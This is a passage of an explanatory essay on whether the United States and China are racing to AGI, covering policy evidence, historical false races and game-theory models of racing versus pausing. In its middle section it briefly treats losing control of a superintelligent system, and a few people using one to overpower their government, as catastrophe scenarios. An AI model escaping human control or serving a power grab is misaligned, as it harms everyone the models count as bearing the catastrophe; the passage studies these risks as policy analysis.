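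The state is more involved, but this is poor evidence of a sprint. The June measures restrict who may use a finished model. They do not fund the next model, merge the companies that might build it or direct their work. They may have slowed research a little, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to its best models. RANE warns that such limits could let Chinese rivals win. Still, the administration showed that it could take two of a leading company's most powerful models off the market without a new law, a power that would be useful to a government planning a sprint.

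American chip policy is also evidence against a sprint. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that AGI would settle the balance of power would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the hardware for building it.

### Will the American state take over?

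Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would go much further. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner expected scientists, executives and officials to agree gradually that AGI was close. A frightening demonstration would then alarm Washington. An AI might, for instance, break into critical systems by itself or help a novice make a biological weapon. Proof that Chinese spies had penetrated the American laboratories could have the same effect. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the government might work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather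 than own the project.

His main reasons were that, in his view, no private company could keep its models safe from Chinese intelligence, and no chief executive should command what would become the most powerful military technology in the world. He also expected the government to act late. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and a full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

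Critics replied that states rarely take over a whole industry because their armed forces need its products. Tank factories run on electricity, for example, but there was never a Manhattan Project for electricity. Armed forces usually buy from open industry and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a stealth bomber. If AGI is an input like electricity, it becomes a weapon only when specialists combine it with secret data and tools, and the government can protect those without controlling the laboratories. Defenders of the forecast answered that electricity never depended on anything as hard to copy as a $100 billion computing cluster. They compared the cluster to uranium enrichment, a difficult step that a government can guard.

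Events so far in 2026 partly support both sides. Fears about cybersecurity brought in the national security agencies at about the time Aschenbrenner expected. The government was also worried about commercial models as the company supplied them, which is evidence against the idea that AI becomes strategically important only after secret additions. But officials restricted access and left development to private companies. The laboratories have not merged, and Congress has not provided trillions of dollars.

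Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project could still come true by the end of 2028. For now, the critics' description of a state that leaves AI development to private companies is more accurate. This arrangement could last, because a government that can restrict a model by directive has less need to run the laboratory that makes it.

### What Beijing wants

Beijing's published plans are mainly about using AI throughout the economy. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, scientific research, schools and government services. He points to two national programmes, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative. In its AI Plus guidelines of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for the uptake of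 AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

China's industrial policy follows similar priorities. The latest Five-Year Plan favours "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world), which is also a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download and adapt, which helps them win users abroad. If China's government expected the first AGI to bring lasting dominance, it would have a strong reason to stop companies giving these models away.

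Chan says that Chinese companies focus on efficiency and adoption partly because they lack the chips and capital to compete on scale, so it is hard to tell how much this focus reflects preference rather than necessity. Beijing might want AGI more if it had a better chance of building it first.

If China succeeds in building a self-sufficient chip industry, it will remove the main obstacle to a Chinese sprint to AGI. Chan describes the effort as "Manhattan Project-like", and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. China has plenty of reason to want its own chips even without AGI, since American controls threaten much of its technology industry.

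The most explicit Chinese plan for superintelligence comes from a company, Alibaba. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the goal. DeepSeek also says it is trying to reach AGI.

Alibaba's roadmap is ambitious, but it plans to invest only a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent around $80 billion in 2025. Wu's speech is good evidence that a major Chinese company wants superintelligence. It would be much stronger evidence of Beijing's aims if the state had adopted the roadmap, but nothing in the AI Plus targets suggests that it has.

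Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Many of these people work in the technology industry, which has an interest in light regulation, though their warning could still be right.

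No public document can rule out a secret Chinese project. But a large one would have to take chips and researchers from companies that are already short of chips, and those companies still publish papers and release strong models. A small or recent project would leave fewer traces.

### How a mistaken belief can start a race

A government cannot simply trust its rival's published plans, so it may start a sprint in response to a threat that does not exist. Suppose officials in Washington see an unexplained data centre in China and launch a project as a precaution, fearing that they would lose the race if they waited for proof. Officials in Beijing now see a real American sprint and have good reason to begin their own, which makes Washington's false belief come true. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of an AI race could push China into one in this way.

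The United States has twice raced hard against a rival that had decided not to compete. The first race was to build the atomic bomb. German scientists had first split the uranium atom, and physicists who had fled Europe were terrified that Hitler would get the bomb. One of them, Leo Szilard, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. In August 1939 he and Einstein warned Roosevelt by letter. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and serious funding followed.

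The German leadership considered a similar programme and decided against it in June 1942. Its scientists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the workers and raw materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German effort, also could not rule out that a nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere.

The Americans did not know that their rival had dropped out. They achieved the first chain reaction in Chicago that December, and most of the Manhattan Project's work was still ahead of them. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb test. In August the United States used its bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. There was a real nuclear race by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had built with help from spies inside the American project.

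The refugees' fear was reasonable given what they knew in 1939. Without that fear, the United States would probably have built the bomb later, though nobody can say how much later, because the spending would have been harder to justify in peacetime. Yet the project continued for three years after its original reason had disappeared.

The second case was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November an advisory panel warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have several hundred by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most of the American bomber force on the ground. The United States rushed to build its own missiles.

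In fact, the Soviet government had decided in 1958 against a rapid build-up. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hid this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 American intelligence revised its estimate. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty.

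Correcting the mistake was also risky. In October 1961 the American deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that Washington knew there was no missile gap. He spoke during a Soviet party congress, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Khrushchev may well have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Some see the speech as one of the causes of the Cuban missile crisis a year later, though that is difficult to prove. The Soviet Union did later build a large missile force.

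These cases show that a mistaken race can happen, but they don't show how common the mistake is. American analysts also made the opposite error when they underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb. Real restraint doesn't always reassure a rival either. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty that followed in 1972, and they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

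Mistakes of this kind may be even easier to make with AI than with missiles and aircraft, which Rendall and colleagues point out are much easier to count. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether the chips inside are running models for customers or training a secret model for the state.

### A race held in check

The United States and China are in a restrained race to AGI. Neither government appears to be sprinting, but either could start quickly if its reasons for holding back disappeared.

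In the United States, private companies are moving so fast that a state project can look unnecessary, and one would also disrupt the services those companies sell. Many officials probably do not believe that AGI is close. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

Chinese leaders have different reasons not to sprint. They lack enough good chips to be confident of winning, and they seem to expect larger gains from using existing AI. Both governments must also consider that a sprint might fail and still provoke the other.

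Some of these restraints are stronger than others. China's chip shortage should last for several years. Officials' doubts about AGI could vanish after one convincing demonstration of AI that improves itself, or one intelligence report, true or false, that the rival has begun a sprint. Washington's trust in private companies depends on their staying ahead, and calls for an American state project would grow much louder if a Chinese laboratory overtook them. The table lists events that would suggest a sprint had begun, along with other possible explanations for them.

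| Event | Why it would suggest a sprint | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress approves tens of billions of dollars a year for a single AGI project | The sum would approach the Manhattan Project's share of the economy | Ordinary science or chip subsidies under a grander name |
| Washington orders AI companies to pool their chips or merge their research | Companies have little reason to do this by themselves | An emergency response to a major cyberattack |
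| Beijing takes control of computing clusters at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other firms | It would gather scarce chips for one purpose | Rationing during a shortage |
| Chinese companies stop publishing their best models | Beijing would be giving up foreign users to protect a lead | Companies want to charge for their models |
| Leading researchers in either country disappear from public view | Secrecy surrounded the atomic bomb project too | Stricter commercial secrecy |
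| Washington ends all sales of advanced AI chips to China | It would give up income to slow its rival | A trade dispute or a crisis over Taiwan |

Any one of these events could be a false alarm, but several at once would be hard to dismiss as false alarms. Speeches, slogans and new task forces are much weaker signs because they take so little effort. A government might take one of the steps in the table for an innocent reason and frighten its rival into a sprint. It could reduce that risk by explaining the step privately beforehand, but a government that was starting a sprint would have good reason to offer the same explanation.

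## Why might states rush even if all would prefer not to?

Two governments can both prefer a slow, careful path to AGI and still rush, because each is afraid of being the only one to hold back. Whether that fear forces a race depends largely on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. If they think it would be only a little worse than losing to a rival, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If they think it would be far worse, each would rather hold back, provided it trusts the other to do the same. Writers on AI disagree about which case describes the United States and China.

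### When attack is easier than defence

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* uses two variables to explain why the security dilemma is much worse in some periods than in others. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy a rival's army and take its land or to protect one's own. The second is whether governments can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. Jervis thought the most dangerous case was when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike, because even a peaceful state must then arm early, in ways that frighten its neighbours.

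One measure of the balance between attack and defence is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack. If less than a dollar is enough, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the responses shrink until they stop. Nobody knows what the figure would be for AGI. If AGI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, no amount of ordinary weaponry would offset it, and a state could protect itself only by building AGI first. If the runner-up could copy the technology within months, or keep nuclear forces that the winner could not disarm, defence would be much cheaper.

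Governments would have to decide whether to race before they knew whether the first AGI would be decisive, and they have misjudged such questions before. European leaders in 1914 mostly expected a short war that favoured the attacker, because Bismarck's wars had gone that way. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the two sides had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. A government that overestimated the advantage of building AGI first could likewise start an unnecessary race.

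It is hard to infer a state's intentions from its AGI project. A state that wants AGI only for protection would buy the same chips, hire the same researchers and train the same kind of model as a state that wants to dominate. Even plainly defensive work can look threatening, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can find them in a rival's.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are almost impossible to tell apart, but they are more hopeful about distinguishing a project to build superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI. They think such a project would need the very largest data centres, which other states can observe from outside. That visibility would help inspectors check a ban on such projects, but it wouldn't show a government whether a rival's project was defensive.

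AGI projects are harder to detect now than when Katzke and Futerman wrote. Even the largest known training run of 2026 needed only a tiny share of the world's AI chips, so a state could hide a run of that size inside its commercial data centres. Katzke and Futerman partly foresaw this, noting that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make projects harder to spot. A sprint that took over most of a country's chips would still be hard to hide.

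Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, so a state that could survive coming second can wait. American officials once argued over whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was so large that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. People now disagree in the same way about whether a state would be safe if a rival built AGI first.

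*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States increase that margin of safety by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. By Jervis's reasoning, this should also weaken the pressure to race, because coming second would be less dangerous. But defences that also protected the United States against retaliation would leave it freer to exploit others, which would make China more anxious. The gain therefore depends on what the defences protect against.

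### Two games with different remedies

Levin and Maas described the sprint as a prisoner's dilemma. The main alternative model is the stag hunt, which Jervis took from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others go hungry. Everyone prefers stag to rabbit, so nobody has a reason to leave unless he doubts the others. But doubt is enough to ruin the hunt, and a hunter who voices it gives the others a reason to doubt him. Writers on AI also call this a trust dilemma, a trust game or a coordination game.

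The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one state, from best (1) to worst (4).

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 4 | 4 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in which outcome a state ranks first and which second, but they call for very different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless because a state that is certain its rival will keep a promise still gains by breaking its own. An agreement therefore has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing cheats or making victory less valuable. In a stag hunt, a state that is confident its rival will hold back has no reason to cheat, so the two sides mainly need a way to show each other that they are doing so. Inspection can provide much of that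 evidence, though even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a rival will not turn hostile later.

Governments can also overlook the option of both sides holding back. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, and concluded that building was better on balance. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which strongly biased the analysis. The argument that "if we don't build AGI, they will" has the same gap, unless whoever makes it has some reason to think the rival would build anyway.

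### The case for a trust game

The usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they count against racing.

A rival that expected a state to gain a decisive advantage from AI would have a reason to attack the project before it finished. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its maker if people lost control of it. A decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if people kept control, the few in charge of the system could overpower their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state which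 puts survival first would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only because it feared that others would.

States could race even if all would prefer not to. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its survival will then build, even though this puts humanity at risk. It would hold back if its estimate for China fell below 10%.

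The conclusion that this is a trust game depends on what governments hope to gain. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want only security, so a world without superintelligence is as good for them as winning the race. Even a modest danger then makes restraint the better choice, as long as rivals hold back too. A government that also wants the wealth and power superintelligence might bring could be tempted to race even against a rival it fully trusted, and only a larger danger would stop it.

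*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple formula for when a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. It assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds, and that a side building alone either wins safely or loses control. If losing control is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the state gains only if the chance of losing control is below 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% if the disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but may still race if it expects the other to.

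The post is partly a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that no treaty could hold because being months behind might mean being "permanently left behind". In the post's model, how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't building. But it does affect how much a state risks by trusting the wrong rival. Aschenbrenner's worry therefore doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma, though it raises the amount of trust a treaty would need.

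### Four variables and a 15% risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller model of two states competing to build superintelligence, with four variables. The *capability gap* is how far one state is ahead. The *winner's advantage* is how much better off the winner is than a state that comes second safely, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for everyone, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. *Technological uncertainty* is how much the result depends on things other than the size of the lead.

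In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. A state that pauses gives up speed for safety and causes no catastrophe if it wins. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control. The model builds on an earlier one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but it replaces their sliding scale of safety with the choice to race or pause, and it allows a catastrophe to outweigh everything a state could gain by winning.

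The 15% comes from surveys of researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These figures fit the model only loosely, because they concern AI in general and don't compare a race with a pause. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that a pause removes all danger.

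"Pause" has an unusual meaning in this model, because even if both states pause, one of them still wins eventually, and safely. The model is therefore more useful for comparing a reckless route to superintelligence with a careful one than for judging a permanent ban.

### A worked example

A simpler version with made-up round numbers illustrates the payoffs. Two equal states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −C to each state. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. A racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time.

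If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state has a 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 probability of winning safely and a 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 probability of causing a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.765 − 0.135C. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| A state's choice | Its payoff if the rival pauses | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
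| Race | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Suppose a state knows that its rival will pause. Racing raises the state's chance of winning from 50% to 90% but carries a 13.5% risk of catastrophe. Racing is better than pausing only if C is below about 1.96, which means that the drop in value from a safe loss to a catastrophe is less than about twice the drop from a safe win to a safe loss.

Now suppose the state knows that its rival will race. Pausing cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 10% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, because the rival will probably win and cause the same danger. Pausing is the better choice only if C is above about 21.7.

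When C is below about 1.96, racing is therefore always best, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.96 and 21.7, it is a trust game, in which each state does best by matching its rival's choice. Above 21.7, pausing is always best. The table shows one value from each range.

| Outcome for one state | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.63 | 0.09 | −2.61 |
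| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −3.33 |
| It pauses, rival races | −0.04 | −0.58 | −3.28 |

In this example, a state with C = 3 should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 38% at C = 5 and 14% at C = 10, which supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still keep states from racing. But at C = 2, close to the border with the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is about 98%, so verification would have to be close to perfect.

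The thresholds also depend on how much a safe loss is worth. If it is worth 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner would share the benefits, the thresholds fall from 1.96 and 21.7 to about 0.48 and 10.3. Restraint becomes easier because a state that pauses and loses gives up less.

The border between the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game is the more solid of the two results. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach it from different assumptions. In their model, the first state to develop AGI gets A, the other gets B, and a state that keeps to a normal pace against an accelerating rival has a chance *x* of being first. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

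(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

and a coordination game when the left side is smaller. The left side is the increase in a state's chance of coming first, multiplied by the prize for coming first. With the numbers above it is 0.4. In the worked example, the expected cost of racing against a pauser is 0.135 × (1 + C), since a catastrophe also destroys the win, and this reaches 0.4 at the same point, C = 1.96.

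The range in which pausing is always best is less secure, because it depends on a careful state sometimes beating a reckless one and so preventing the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that both states suffer the full harm if either accelerates, so holding back alone achieves nothing and racing is always the best response to a rival that races. If they are right, even an extreme fear of catastrophe would not lead one state to stop by itself.

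C depends on how a government regards defeat as well as on how seriously it takes extinction. A government that takes extinction seriously might be expected to put C far above 2, but C will be close to zero if it thinks that living under a rival's domination would be almost as bad as extinction, because the gap between a safe loss and a catastrophe is then small. It will then race even against a rival it trusts. Hostility alone could bring a government to that position, even if it doubts none of the warnings about AI.

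### Leaders, laggards and luck

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, or "worlds", depending on how large the gap between two states is and how much they fear a catastrophe. In *Preemption*, both states race. In *Trust*, each does what it expects the other to do. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause whatever the other does. In *Subversion*, the state in front pauses and the one behind races.

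Subversion arises because a lead changes what each side gains by racing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides raced or both paused. Racing adds little to its chances and brings a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. With the full winner's advantage and low uncertainty, the formulas imply that the leader pauses even against a racer once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause but 38% if it races while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6.

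On these numbers, the United States would have the best reason to slow down because of its large lead in computing power, and China would have the best reason to hurry. Their present behaviour doesn't fit this well, since China seems more interested in using AI throughout its economy than in sprinting. The model may fit China less well because it ignores what a sprint would cost. It assumes that a state far behind loses almost nothing by trying, when such a state would really have to spend more than a hundred billion dollars a year on a small chance of success.

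The next table applies the formulas to equal states. Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust game.

| Conditions | Racing always best below | Pausing always best above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, higher uncertainty | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| A safe loss is worth 0.3, low uncertainty | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

More uncertainty makes it easier for states to pause, because racing improves their chances less. When uncertainty is low, a state that races has an 82% chance of beating an equal rival that pauses. Doubling the uncertainty lowers this to 68%. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so it works more like luck. A real chance that nobody could succeed would give states another reason to save the money.

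This gives some support to Levin and Maas's prediction that restraint will weaken once states know how to build AGI. As the science matures, luck should matter less and effort more. Two equal states with C = 1 would move from a trust game to a prisoner's dilemma as uncertainty fell from the higher level to the lower one. They could begin to race without becoming more hostile or less worried about safety.

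Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, which would make them less likely to rush. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed later that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is two or three years old. Washington has talked more about winning since then, and surveys of the public are weak evidence of how much a president fears a catastrophe. It is therefore unclear whether governments' fear is rising or falling.

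### What the models leave out

The people who decide for a state don't face the same payoffs as the state. An American president, who has to think about elections every four years, may prefer a visible lead now to a lower risk of disaster a decade later. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to avoid dying of old age. American and Chinese firms already compete hard for profit, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their firms do. A government that chose to pause might still have to force its own companies to comply.

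Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the risks in the same way. If they don't, the less worried one can decide the outcome for both. Suppose, in the worked example, that Washington puts C at 1 and Beijing puts it at 10. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would much prefer a mutual pause, but if Washington races, Beijing gets −1.08 by racing and −1.25 by pausing, so it races too. For a mutual pause, both governments have to be convinced of the danger, and each has to know that the other is convinced.

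A third state makes it harder for each state to trust that all the others will pause. Suppose a state will pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that everyone else will, and it gives each rival an 80% chance of pausing. With one rival, it pauses. With two rivals who decide independently, the chance that both pause is only 64%, so it races. Roussel and colleagues expect the same effect in their own model, though they haven't worked it out. The effect may be small for now, because Europe and the Gulf states would struggle to sprint alone.

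States can often cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly. Jervis recommends dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it hasn't. Two states could agree to hold back for six months, check each other's compliance, and then renew the agreement. The threat of ending it would discourage cheating, as long as neither side knew which round would be the last. If both knew, each would plan to cheat in the last round, so neither would have a reason to comply in the round before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

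AGI is a difficult case because its arrival may end the game, so a state that wins by cheating may never face punishment. Abraham and colleagues model this by giving AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round. In the simplest version, the states keep to one policy throughout, and each must gain something extra from holding back together in every round without AGI, such as income from trade or fewer accidents.

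Suppose the gain from racing is 0.4 and the expected loss is 0.1, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, a mutual pause must be only about 0.016 better per round than accelerating alone for the pause to hold. If the chance is 50%, it must be 0.3 better, or 19 times as much. An agreement that holds while AGI is distant could therefore fail as AGI gets close, even if both governments have kept every promise.

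Root (2026) is less optimistic about repetition in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In this model of the United States and China, repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. The effect of repetition evidently depends on what states gain and risk between rounds.

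In all these models, including those with many rounds, one state reaches AGI or superintelligence first and collects the prize. If progress instead comes as a series of smaller advances, a state that loses one can recover, so it has less reason to gamble on any single advance. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the competition to a pentathlon, in which an athlete can do badly in one discipline and still win.

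Even without a finish line, a state that came second might continue with its own project and lose control of it, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. A careful winner would therefore not make everyone safe unless it could also stop or help the others. Coming second might even be an advantage, contrary to what most governments fear. Abraham and colleagues note that a laggard could benefit from the leader's work. If copying a finished system turned out to be much cheaper than inventing it, a government could do better by letting its rival pay to develop it first.

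## What happens to safety when states hurry?

Hurrying makes an AI disaster more likely whenever a state can improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. The added risk depends on how many rivals there are, how badly each wants to beat the others and what they know about one another's progress. A government could run a safer project than competing companies do, because it can impose one set of rules on everyone involved, but it may not want strict rules if it is racing a rival.

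### Trading safety for speed

States can take some safety precautions and skip others, rather than racing recklessly or pausing entirely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for any number of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning team's AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is that team's safety level.

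A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, because the differences in capability are usually larger than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions.

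Suppose two teams with full enmity know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.4 (capability minus safety), and the weaker team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That gives the weaker team an almost 20% chance of success, which is better than the zero it gets by losing. The stronger team can foresee this, so it lowers its safety to 0.3 and scores 0.6. The weaker team could match that score only by taking no precautions at all, so the stronger team wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

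In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, the leader in this example could keep its safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), again capped at 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The table shows the chance of disaster in four situations, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

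| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams increase the danger, with one exception. They can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

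The percentages are useful for comparing situations but not as forecasts. They depend on the assumption that a team's score rises by exactly as much as its safety falls. Real precautions sometimes save time, such as when a test catches a fault that would have ruined months of later work.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such a contest. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps but raised the risk of a setback if they won, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither of the preregistered predictions held up. Players behaved much the same whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

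In exploratory analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was robust, but the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is a poor guide to how governments would treat a shared danger.

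### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows how strong any team is, including itself. Each team then has the same chance of winning as the others and little reason to gamble by cutting precautions. If a team learns that it is weak, gambling becomes more attractive. When all teams know each other's strength, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it cuts precautions to stay in front.

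Public knowledge can be more or less dangerous than private knowledge, depending on the situation. As skill becomes more important, all the teams being weak soon becomes very unlikely, while close races remain fairly common. Public knowledge is then more dangerous under full enmity (last row of the table), but it can be safer when there is less enmity (third row).

These results also depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two states and adds luck. A state that is ahead by a score of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. In the case the paper illustrates, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When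 *m* is lower, a state gains less by cutting corners in a close race, and two states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

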